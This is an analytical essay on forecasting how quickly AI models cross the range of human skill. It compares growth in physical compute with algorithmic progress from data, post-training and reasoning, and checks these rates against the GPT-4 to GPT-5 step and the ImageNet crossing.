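Millidge (2025), *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. The main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger dataset with much synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tests developers use to compare models. AI companies also pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the firms that organize this work, each had annual revenue of around $1 billion.

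Millidge based this on experience in the field and gave no detailed measurements, but suggested an experiment to settle the question. Researchers could train old and new model designs on both old and new data, with the same compute, and see whether the new designs or the new data help more.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published model recipe and one public dataset, then trained the combinations from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the results on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to using 12 times more compute, while switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times more.

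These factors are equivalent to 1.51 times a year for data and 1.24 for models. Changing both together gave 1.57 times a year (0.20 OOMs), well below the product of 1.87. Over six years, that is a factor of 15 instead of 44, so a forecaster who multiplied the two gains would overestimate progress, even though Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent. The combined rate suits a modern width better than the 2024 estimate does, because its reference recipe is GPT-2, which is already a Transformer.

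The study's estimate may still be too low for frontier models, since runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP miss most gains that grow with scale. The study also leaves out post-training, synthetic data and data from human experts. Patel and Han argue that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they kept very large runs from failing, a benefit that hardly shows up as efficiency in a small run. Those improvements matter for a crossing because they allow physical compute to grow, so gC already includes their effect.

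The gain from better data could be smaller at the frontier. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same collection of web pages, and selection helps a small model more because it has little capacity to spare for useless text. A large model can also learn from poor text, and strict filtering leaves so little data that the model must be trained on it many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough compute, not filtering the data works best.

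*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a more gradual version of this effect. In one dataset, the best share of the text to keep grew in proportion to compute^0.25, or about 1.8-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. In another, the exponent was 0.14. At 10²³ FLOP, the predicted best choice was to keep the top 30 percent of the first dataset and the top 10 percent of the second. A filter that works well in a small experiment may therefore be too strict for a frontier run.

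The bigger problem is that data gains may not carry over to the skill in question. Training with more compute tends to improve a model at almost everything, whereas new data mostly helps with tasks that resemble it. Patel and Han saw this with the Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions. Models trained on it did worse on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES tests little of that material. They expect tests of coding or problem solving would have given very different results.

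Recent frontier models may show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have deliberately tried to improve models and a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This result is weak evidence because the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, which is too short to detect a change reliably.

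This matters for widths that use one skill to stand in for another, as Greenblatt's uses general exams for professional ability. Training data written to resemble exam questions could move a model quickly across the range of exam scores but more slowly across the range of professional ability. A forecaster should count the full gain when estimating the exam crossing, but only the gain that appears on realistic professional tasks when estimating the professional crossing. Ho can't quantify how much test-focused training should lower estimates of progress, but thinks the reduction should be slight because models generalize to some extent.

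The origin of the data also matters. Expert-written examples can teach the best model something new, and so can a model's own attempts if a computer checks which ones succeeded. Training on a stronger model's answers is a form of distillation and mainly helps weaker models catch up.

### Post-training and reasoning

Post-training can bring very large gains with little extra compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance by the same amount. Most gains were between about 5 and 30 times, and the extra training usually took less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

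| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Where it applies | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | Factual, mathematical and date questions | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | Many tests | 10 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 | A mathematics test | 200 times higher |
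| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | A range of tests | Unchanged |
| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 | Following instructions; no gain on many other language tests | Unchanged |

These gains are hard to use in a forecast. InstructGPT's factor of 3,900, or 3.6 OOMs, would take a model across a 2-OOM range if it applied to every skill, but it applies mainly to following instructions. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' experiments and have little confidence in any single one. They also don't know how much the techniques would improve a model when combined, or how the gains change with training compute.

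The switch to reasoning models helped with a wider range of tasks. Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, fitted a curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models to their pretraining compute. They estimated from it that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1, its probable reasoning counterpart, on a test of difficult science questions. Across several models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

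The gain from reasoning varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped little with creative writing or guessing a photo's location. Mathematics scores improved most, perhaps because correct answers are easy to check and reward.

Developers switched from ordinary models to reasoning models only once. If a tenfold gain (1 OOM) like that comes every five years, it adds an average of 0.2 OOMs a year to gA. A forecaster who puts 1.0 into the formula assumes a gain that large every year. It is better to subtract a one-time gain from the width that remains, and only if the gain arrives during the crossing.

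Progress doesn't seem to have returned to its old pace after the switch. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, scores on its index of general capability rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. A single jump would have raised the scores once without changing how fast they grew afterward. The faster pace could come from further improvements in reasoning methods, which belong in gA. It could also come from growth in the compute developers use for reinforcement learning, which belongs in gC. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* explains that this growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of a developer's training compute.

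The gains from reasoning training may also depend on scale. A model learns from reinforcement only if some of its attempts succeed, and small models may succeed too rarely. Forethought considers it likely that the gains increase with model size, though nobody has measured this as directly as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. In that case, some of the gain from reasoning training would also fade if training runs stopped growing.

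### Extra computation at run time

Reasoning models also do better because they think for longer before they answer. Ho and Berg separated this from the effect of training by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. They assumed the newer model was the older one plus some reasoning training. Training and extended thinking contributed about equally, each supplying a factor of about 3 in a tenfold gain. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text.

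Run-time computation is a separate input because it is used again for every answer and a user can increase it without training a new model. The amount of training compute it can replace also varies by technique. Choosing the best of 100 answers took 2.3 OOMs more computation per answer and improved the results as much as at least 1.4 OOMs of extra training compute. Asking a model to reason step by step took 1 OOM more per answer and helped as much as at least 0.95 OOMs of extra training compute.

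A forecaster who measures the width of the human range in training compute assumes that models at both ends use similar amounts of computation per answer. If the model at the top uses 20 times as much, part of its advantage comes from run-time computation, and crossing the range through training alone would take more compute than the comparison suggests. The forecaster should either hold computation per answer fixed and count only the factor of about 3 from training, or add run-time computation as a third input with its own growth rate. That rate depends on how much users will pay and how long they will wait, which have little to do with the growth of training runs.

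### A test for including a gain

Five questions decide whether a gain belongs in gA:

1. Would it improve the best model at today's largest training budget, without help from a stronger model? If not, it is a catch-up gain, and the forecaster should leave it out.
2. Did the recipe that gave the width already include it? If so, leave it out, except for later improvements to the method.
3. Does it appear on the skill in question? If researchers measured it only on other tasks, reduce it or leave it out.
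4. Is it likely to recur? If it is a one-time jump, subtract it from the width instead of adding it to the yearly rate.
5. Does it come from more computation? Extra training compute belongs in gC, and extra computation per answer needs its own term.

For a crossing that begins in late 2026, the original switch to reasoning models adds nothing to gA, because the best models at the start of the crossing already reason. Reasoning training adds to gA only through the extra capability that developers will get from the same amount of it in 2027 and 2028.

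## How much the crossing time shortens

At the usual rates, effective compute grows by a factor of 12 to 15 a year, and counting algorithmic progress shortens the crossing time by 41 to 44 percent. This reduction applies when the width of the human skill range is measured with a fixed training recipe or stated in effective compute, but not when it is measured as a gap between models from different dates.

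Other forecasters use similar totals. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10 times a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses 10. At that rate, AI would cross a range of 2 OOMs in 2.0 years.

### Crossing times for four widths

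The table gives the crossing time in years.

| Width | 4 times a year, physical only | 5 times a year, physical only | 12 times a year (4 × 3) | 15 times a year (5 × 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOMs | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 1 OOM | 1.66 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 2 OOMs | 3.32 | 2.86 | 1.85 | 1.70 |
| 4 OOMs | 6.64 | 5.72 | 3.71 | 3.40 |

These widths cover most of the estimates for human skill ranges, from 0.43 OOMs in the AlphaGo Zero run to Greenblatt's 4.2 to 5 OOMs for a large profession. A forecaster can find the crossing time for any other width by multiplying the width by the time for 1 OOM. For example, crossing the 2.6 OOMs between the skilled generalist and the domain expert takes 2.2 to 2.4 years counting algorithmic progress and 3.7 to 4.3 years without it.

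### The proportional cut

The crossing takes W / gC years with physical compute alone and W / (gC + gA) years with both kinds of growth. Dividing the second time by the first removes W and leaves gC / (gC + gA). The cut is whatever remains:

cut = 1 − gC / (gC + gA) = gA / (gC + gA)

Counting algorithmic progress shortens the estimated crossing time by the share of growth in effective compute that comes from better methods, with growth measured in orders of magnitude per year. If efficiency triples each year, the crossing time shortens by 0.48 / 1.08, or 44 percent, when physical compute grows fourfold a year, and by 0.48 / 1.18, or 41 percent, when it grows fivefold.

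The number of years saved depends on the width of the range. At 4 times physical growth, counting algorithmic progress saves about four months on a range of 0.5 OOMs and nearly three years on a range of 4 OOMs. A forecaster who chooses the wrong rate may never notice the error on a narrow range, but on a wide range it could move the end of the crossing from one decade into the next.

Algorithmic progress shortens the crossing time by a larger fraction if physical compute grows more slowly. If the compute used in training runs grew only 2.5 times a year, as chip sales do, while algorithmic efficiency kept tripling, AI would cross 2 OOMs in 2.3 years. With physical compute alone it would take 5.0 years, so the cut is 55 percent. The true cut would probably be somewhat smaller, because algorithmic progress would eventually slow too.

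### Faster algorithmic progress

The threefold rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain part of the calculation so far, so the next table varies only that rate and keeps physical growth at 4.5 times a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | gA, OOMs a year | Cut | Time to cross 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 percent | 3.06 years |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 32 percent | 2.10 years |
| 2.1 times | 0.32 | 33 percent | 2.05 years |
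| 3 times | 0.48 | 42 percent | 1.77 years |
| 6 times | 0.78 | 54 percent | 1.40 years |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 60 percent | 1.21 years |
| 50 times | 1.70 | 72 percent | 0.85 years |

Each further increase in the rate of algorithmic progress shortens the crossing time by less. Going from no progress to a threefold gain a year saves 1.3 years. Tripling the gain again, to 9 times a year, saves another six months, and tripling it once more, to 27 times, saves just over three months. Every tripling adds 0.48 OOMs a year, but to a larger total, so the total grows by a smaller proportion each time.

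Algorithmic progress halves the crossing time if it matches physical growth, at 4.5 times a year. Cutting the time by three quarters requires gA to be three times gC, which is a gain of 4.5³, or about 91 times a year. Even the highest published rates therefore have a limited effect. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an interval that extends to 200 times a year. If that upper rate applied at the frontier, which is doubtful, AI would cross 2 OOMs in about eight months, only two months sooner than at 50 times a year.

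Leaving out algorithmic progress is usually a worse mistake than choosing a poor value for it. For a range of 2 OOMs, a forecaster who assumes no algorithmic progress when the true rate is 2 times a year is off by nearly a year, while one who assumes 2 when the true rate is 10 is off by slightly less. This would not hold if the true rate were close to 1. If Whitfill's argument about selection bias is right and the threefold estimate should be about 1.13, algorithmic progress shortens the crossing time by only 8 percent, and physical compute alone gives nearly the right answer.

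### Uncertainty in the rates and in the width

Genewein and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in each growth factor compounds when a forecaster multiplies them. Epoch AI puts the growth of physical compute at 4 to 6 times a year, and Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, in his essay for Epoch AI, has an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. The combined growth rate could therefore be 8 to 300 times a year, a 37-fold range. But the crossing time depends on the logarithm of that rate, which runs from 0.90 to 2.48 OOMs a year, so the estimated time varies less than threefold.

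The width is already measured in OOMs, so no logarithm reduces the effect of its uncertainty. If the width doubles, so does the crossing time. Published guesses differ by a factor of four or more. Greenblatt's figures for Redwood Research range from 1 to 6 standard deviations of human ability per OOM. Davidson estimates a different quantity, the gap across the economy, and his range is eightfold.

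The following table changes one input at a time from a central case of 2 OOMs, 4.5 times physical growth per year and 3 times algorithmic progress per year. In the central case, the crossing takes 1.77 years.

| Input | Range | Crossing time | Longest divided by shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical growth | 4 to 6 times a year | 1.85 to 1.59 years | 1.2 |
| Algorithmic progress | 2 to 10 times a year | 2.10 to 1.21 years | 1.7 |
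| Algorithmic progress, wider range | 2 to 50 times a year | 2.10 to 0.85 years | 2.5 |
| Width | 1 to 4 OOMs | 0.88 to 3.54 years | 4.0 |

The width of the human skill range contributes the most uncertainty to the crossing time, even with the widest range for algorithmic progress. If the inputs are independent and their ranges are about equally likely to contain the truth, each input adds variance to the logarithm of the crossing time roughly in proportion to the square of the logarithm of the ratio in the last column. With the widest range for algorithmic progress, the width accounts for about 70 percent of the variance, algorithmic progress for nearly 30 percent and physical growth for about 1 percent. Combining the ranges under these assumptions gives a crossing time of roughly seven months to three years.

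So the width of the human skill range most needs better measurement, and another estimate of growth in physical compute would add very little. Researchers could give the same tasks to a sample of practitioners and to a family of models trained with one recipe at several sizes, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Current open families may not reach the top of the range on hard tasks, in which case the researchers would have to extrapolate.

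Tadepalli reached a different conclusion, but he was asking whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. In his simulations, learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. Research keeps accelerating only if efficiency grows faster than the research effort behind it. His central estimate of the ratio between those growth rates is 1.07, so a small change in the efficiency rate can reverse the answer. Crossing time has no such threshold, and his model does not include the width of the human skill range.

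The inputs aren't always independent. The Rosetta Stone scale uses the same slope, k, to convert a capability gap into a width and yearly improvements in methods into an efficiency gain, so an error in k changes both by the same factor. The forecaster can reduce this problem by working in capability points from the start. With 0.65 OOMs of new compute a year and 0.39 points per OOM, physical growth adds about 0.25 points a year. Ho and colleagues (2025) looked directly at how much capability rose at a given amount of compute, and found a median of around 0.4 points a year. The total is 0.65 points a year, so the 1.00 points from skilled generalist to domain expert take about 1.5 years.

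The three Llama families gave widths of 2.2 to 3.6 OOMs for that gap, a difference of more than 60 percent. Calculating in points gives a crossing time that ranges only from 1.4 to 1.7 years, because k affects only the part of the growth that comes from compute. The 0.4 is a rough estimate from limited data, but an error in it is easier to spot than two linked errors in OOMs.

Errors can also reinforce each other. In Davidson's simulation, if advanced AI is easy to build, the gap is smaller and developers also cross it faster, because they can still devote more of the world's chips to one training run. This is one reason his results vary so widely, with the middle 60 percent running from 1.2 to 7.6 years.

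### A one-time tenfold gain

A single large discovery works differently from a faster yearly rate. If a new method multiplies efficiency by 10 once, it removes 1 OOM from the remaining distance:

T = (W − 1) / (gC + gA)

At 1.13 OOMs a year, the discovery saves 1 / 1.13, or about 0.9 years, however wide the range is. The proportional saving is therefore smaller for wider ranges. The discovery halves the time to cross 2 OOMs, from 1.8 years to 0.9, but cuts the time to cross 4 OOMs by only a quarter, from 3.5 years to 2.7.

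If a forecaster mistakenly adds the gain to the yearly rate, gA rises from 0.48 to 1.48 and the total from 1.13 to 2.13. Crossing the range of 4 OOMs then appears to take 1.9 years, which is 29 percent too short. For 2 OOMs the same mistake gives 0.94 years instead of 0.88, so a forecaster who tested the method only on that range would think it worked.

A discovery that comes late can save less time. On a range of 2 OOMs, AI has only 0.87 OOMs left to cross after the first year, so a tenfold gain at that point finishes the crossing at once and saves about nine months instead of the full eleven.

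The switch to reasoning models produced a gain of about this size on average, but Epoch AI's estimates for individual tests ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain. At 1.13 OOMs a year, a similar discovery could save from zero to 1.8 years, depending on the skill.

Most discoveries are much smaller. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. At 1.13 OOMs a year, an extra gain of 1.2 times saves under four weeks, and an extra doubling saves about three months. Six improvements of 1.2 times in a year, if they combine fully, already produce the threefold yearly gain (1.2⁶ = 2.99). The forecaster should therefore subtract only discoveries beyond the usual ones, because gA already includes those.

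### Release dates and changing rates

The formula treats progress as continuous, but the public sees it only when a developer releases a model. Release dates compiled by Epoch AI show five steps from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with gaps of one to about three months. Anthropic took four steps from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.7 in eleven months, with gaps of two to four months. A calculated crossing time of three months therefore means one or two releases from a given developer, and the difference between 2.6 and 3.4 months is too small to matter.

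The steps are also uneven. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, and four weeks later GPT-5.2 scored 4 points above GPT-5.1. With a jump like that, one model could be below a narrow range and the next above it. Releases from several developers fill some of the gaps, but for ranges of 0.5 OOMs or less, a forecaster should still answer "within a few releases" instead of giving a number of months.

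For wide ranges, the bigger problem is that both rates may change before the crossing ends. Suppose gA rises steadily from 0.48 to 0.96 over the first two years and keeps rising at the same pace, while gC stays at 0.65. AI then crosses a range of 0.5 OOMs only 4 percent sooner than the constant-rate formula predicts. It crosses 2 OOMs in 1.5 years instead of 1.8, and 4 OOMs in 2.7 years instead of 3.5, which is 22 percent sooner.

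The pace of recent progress has varied greatly. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a gap on its index would take three and a half years to cross at the pace of non-reasoning models, but a year and a half at the pace since reasoning models appeared.

AI may now be starting to speed up the research behind algorithmic progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose and interpret machine-learning experiments. On eight research problems, each model proposed experiments, and the same separate coding agent ran them every time. At least two human experts tackled each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less experimental compute than the experts to reach the same score (interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one thirtieth of the cost. This measure of frontier models' skill has doubled about every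 three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If a company's researchers became 2.3 times better at using experimental compute, algorithmic progress wouldn't necessarily become 2.3 times faster. Suppose, for example, that the rate of progress grows with the square root of experimental compute. Then gA would rise from 0.48 to 0.72, and AI would cross 2 OOMs in 1.5 years instead of 1.8. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the estimated chance that improving research judgment alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent.

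The effect may be smaller, for two reasons. The problems in TasteVal give quick feedback and fit on a single chip, which is rarely true of a frontier training run. Also, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no acceleration. A forecaster could reasonably keep gA constant for a crossing of about a year, but for a range of 4 OOMs should also calculate the time with a rising gA and report both.

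## Checking the two rates against past progress

A forecaster can use past progress to test whether to count algorithmic progress. The test requires knowing how much capability a tenfold increase in compute adds when the training recipe stays the same. Multiplying that amount by the yearly growth of physical compute in orders of magnitude gives how fast the best models would have improved from added compute alone. The best language models improved about twice as fast as that.

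### The speed of the best language models

The Rosetta Stone scale suits this test because Ho and colleagues (2025), a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, built it without using release dates or training compute. They fitted one equation to 1,324 benchmark scores:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Most models took only some of the benchmarks, but there was enough overlap to compare models that had no benchmark in common.

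On this scale, the capability of the best available model rose by 0.55 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of benchmarks. When the team refitted the scale 100 times with randomly selected benchmarks, the median was 0.54 points a year. Models' estimated capability was only 0.12 points higher on benchmarks that developers advertise than on other benchmarks, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

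To measure compute's contribution, the team used three families of Meta's models: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Each family has four models of different sizes that share a recipe, so their scores show the effect of compute alone. The average slope, k, is 0.168, so each OOM of compute adds 0.39 points.

Physical compute growing 4.5 times a year therefore adds only 0.25 points a year, less than half of the observed 0.55. The full 0.55 points correspond to 1.42 OOMs a year, so better methods have to supply the other 0.77 OOMs, a factor of about 6. The usual threefold gain brings the total to only 1.13 OOMs, or 0.44 points a year, just below the interval.

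The two parts fit together neatly almost by construction. Ho and colleagues calculated b for each model by subtracting the effect of compute from its capability, then measured how fast b rose among the best models. The result, 0.30 points a year, includes everything that compute doesn't explain, such as better data, post-training, and longer thinking at run time. Longer thinking at run time doesn't belong in gA.

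The shortfall is better evidence. The value of k comes from comparing models within a family, and the growth of compute comes from estimates of training runs. Neither depends on how fast capability rose, so together they could have predicted 0.55 points a year, but their prediction fell short.

A larger k would reduce the shortfall. The next table repeats the calculation with each available value of k, keeping physical growth at 4.5 times a year.

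| Models used to estimate k | k | Points a year from physical compute | Share of the observed 0.55 | Algorithmic gain needed for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 33 percent | 22 times a year |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.25 | 46 percent | 6 times a year |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.27 | 49 percent | 5 times a year |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 55 percent | 3.5 times a year |
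| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.33 | 60 percent | 2.7 times a year |

For physical compute to explain all the progress, k would have to be about 0.37, nearly twice the highest value from any family. Even 0.22 is probably too high, because it comes from a fit across models with different recipes. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimated effect of compute includes some of the gain from methods.

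The data favor counting algorithmic progress but leave its size very uncertain. With the statistical uncertainty within each family included, the estimates run from 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the low k for Llama 3.1, which produces the highest rates, but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also regressed capability on compute and release date, which gave an estimate of 20 times a year, but such regressions usually have trouble separating the effects of compute and algorithmic progress.

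### The change of pace in 2024

Progress also sped up, which a single yearly rate doesn't show. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 points a year afterward. With the average k and steady growth in physical compute, the earlier rate requires an algorithmic gain of 1.8 times a year, and the later rate requires 13 times a year.

The test used to find the break isn't reliable by itself. On simulated data with no acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. But Epoch AI later compared eight possible curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, and found a similar change on three of four measures. Reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times faster.

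Epoch AI finds a similar split in the latest version of the index, which has data to September 2026. The best score rose by 6 points a year for ordinary models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year for reasoning models. The index uses the same method as the Rosetta Stone scale but different units. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 1 point on the Rosetta Stone scale is roughly 24 points on the index.

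The Llama 3.1 models allow a new calculation in these units. Those with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0, and Epoch AI puts their training compute at 7.2 × 10²³, 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A straight line through the three gives about 8 index points per OOM, equivalent to a k of about 0.15. This is closer to the values for the other two families than the original estimate of 0.12 was.

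At 8 index points per OOM, physical compute growing 4.5-fold a year adds about 5 points a year. That is little more than a third of the 14 points a year that reasoning models gained, but almost all of the 6 points a year that ordinary models gained. On these figures, a forecaster looking only at 2023 and 2024 could conclude that algorithmic progress hardly mattered.

That conclusion depends on the best models following the compute trend, but most didn't. Their compute grew by at most 0.19 OOMs a year after GPT-4, which would add only 1.5 index points. The remaining 4.5 points would require an algorithmic gain of about 3.6 times a year, close to the usual estimate. GPT-4.5, the last model in the slower trend, is an important exception because OpenAI trained it with much more compute.

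### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

GPT-5, at its highest thinking setting, scores 1.05 points above GPT-4 on the Rosetta Stone scale. To get the same improvement with GPT-4's methods, OpenAI would have needed about 520 times GPT-4's compute (2.7 OOMs more), or about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is more than 20 times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training compute, but Epoch AI thinks it was probably less than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each full generation of GPT models, and GPT-4.5 was half a generation, so it may have used about 10 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI also expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which used about 24 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI separately estimated from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 used only 3 times GPT-4's compute, but an estimate based on scores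 can't help separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

The following table shows how much of the 2.7 OOMs each assumption leaves for better methods over the 2.4 years between the two releases.

| GPT-5's compute relative to GPT-4's | OOMs from physical compute | OOMs left for better methods | Implied algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.5 | 2.2 | 8.6 times a year |
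| 10 times | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5.2 times a year |
| 24 times, as much as Grok 4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.6 times a year |
| 37 times, if it had followed the 4.5-fold trend | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.0 times a year |

Better methods contributed a lot in every row. The first two rows are the most plausible, and they suggest a rate of 5 to 9 times a year. Part of this gain came from GPT-5's longer thinking at run time, so the gain from training methods was smaller.

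The total almost exactly matches the usual rates, at which effective compute grows 13.5 times a year and gains 2.7 OOMs in 2.4 years. But at those rates, physical compute would have supplied well over half of the increase, and it probably supplied much less. A forecaster could have correctly predicted when GPT-5's capability would arrive while being wrong about both rates.

This pair also shows how a dated-model gap can fail. If GPT-5 used 3 times GPT-4's compute, the gap in physical compute between them is 0.48 OOMs. At the trend rate of 0.65 OOMs per year, that gap would take nine months to cross. The step took 29 months because physical compute grew much more slowly than the trend.

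Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4.5 gives a very different estimate. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and scores 2.09, which is 0.49 points, or about 1.3 OOMs, above GPT-4. If it used 10 times GPT-4's compute, better methods contributed less than 0.3 OOMs in two years, or a factor of about 1.4 per year. If it used nearly as much compute as Grok 4, physical compute explains the whole improvement.

GPT-5 then gained another 0.56 points within six months, probably with less compute, because OpenAI had turned to post-training. Methods improved unevenly, so the trend across many developers is a better guide to algorithmic progress than two models from one developer. Such a pair can make progress look negligible or very fast, depending on whether a jump in methods came between them.

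### Crossing from skilled generalist to domain expert

The trends above measure speed in points, but human scores on the same kind of scale can be used to check a crossing time directly. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* fitted a line to the three best models at each date. The line reached the skilled generalist level in February 2024 and the domain expert level in May 2025, so the crossing took 15 months.

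The rough width of 2.6 OOMs for this gap is based on counting the Lab's points as equal to the original study's, but the Lab's points seem to be smaller. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5 are 0.98 points apart in the original study and nearly 1.3 in the Lab's version. Correcting for this reduces the width to about 2.0 OOMs.

| Growth rate used | Predicted time to cross 2.0 OOMs |
|---|---|
| Physical compute only, 4.5 times a year | 3.1 years |
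| With a threefold algorithmic gain | 1.8 years |
| With a sixfold algorithmic gain | 1.4 years |
| Actual crossing | 1.25 years |

Counting algorithmic progress gives a much better prediction, and the sixfold rate comes closest. This test isn't fully independent of the earlier one, since most of the benchmarks are the same and the sixfold rate comes from the same study. Most of the crossing also happened after the pace changed in 2024, so a rate averaged over a longer period should be somewhat too slow for it.

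The human levels are less certain than the models' scores. The skilled generalist's score on a hard mathematics test, for example, comes from one computer science PhD student, who got 40 percent. The Lab also had to leave out tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, because including them ranked the average human above the domain expert. This happened because researchers had mostly given ordinary people the easy tests and experts the hard ones. The 15 months therefore apply to technical and scientific exam questions, and crossing the human range in professional work could take longer.

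### ImageNet and narrow skills

Image classification is an older example of a completed crossing. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used a contest in which a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. The untrained level was a 19 percent error rate, the median for five people connected with the project who tried the task. The trained level was 5.1 percent, the error rate of an annotator who had practiced on a few hundred images.

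AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3 percent. A 152-layer network called ResNet passed the trained level in 2015, with an error rate of about 4.5 percent. Reaching the bottom of the range had taken more than 14 years of work, and crossing it took three more. The top of the range is uncertain because few people practice this task seriously, and a more talented annotator might have done better.

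Two studies estimated how fast algorithms for this task improved. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 well-known models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year (0.23 OOMs). *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* fitted an equation to a larger set of published models and found a halving every nine months, or 2.5 times a year (0.40 OOMs). Its interval for the halving time, 4 to 25 months, corresponds to gains of 8 to 1.4 times a year.

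The nine-month figure suits this crossing better. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, which is near the bottom of the human range. Old methods could reach that level with moderately more compute, so the advantage of new methods looks small. In the newer study, the halving time falls from 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy on the first guess to 5.4 months for 84 percent, and to less than a month for 88 percent.

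The crossing depended heavily on better algorithms. The newer study split the accuracy gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a smaller version of the 2015 network, among algorithms, compute and the amount of training data. It replaced AlexNet's three inputs with ResNet-50's in every possible order and averaged the effect of each change. Algorithms accounted for 65 percent of the gain and compute for 35 percent. Data contributed nothing because both models were trained on the same number of images.

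These shares allow a rough estimate of how fast compute grew. Four halvings in three years make algorithms 16 times more efficient, or 1.2 OOMs. If compute contributed about half as much, it grew by roughly 0.65 OOMs, or 4.5-fold, between AlexNet and ResNet-50. The 152-layer version has about three times as many layers, so it needs about three times as much compute as ResNet-50 and roughly 13 times as much as AlexNet, an increase of 1.1 OOMs over three years. Physical compute for the leading image classifiers therefore grew about 2.4-fold a year, well below the fourfold growth for notable AI models overall.

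Adding the two contributions gives a fixed-recipe width of about 2.3 OOMs. Suppose a forecaster in 2012 had known this width.

| Growth rates used | OOMs a year | Predicted time to cross 2.3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute for image classification only | 0.38 | 6 years |
| Physical compute and algorithms for image classification | 0.78 | 3 years |
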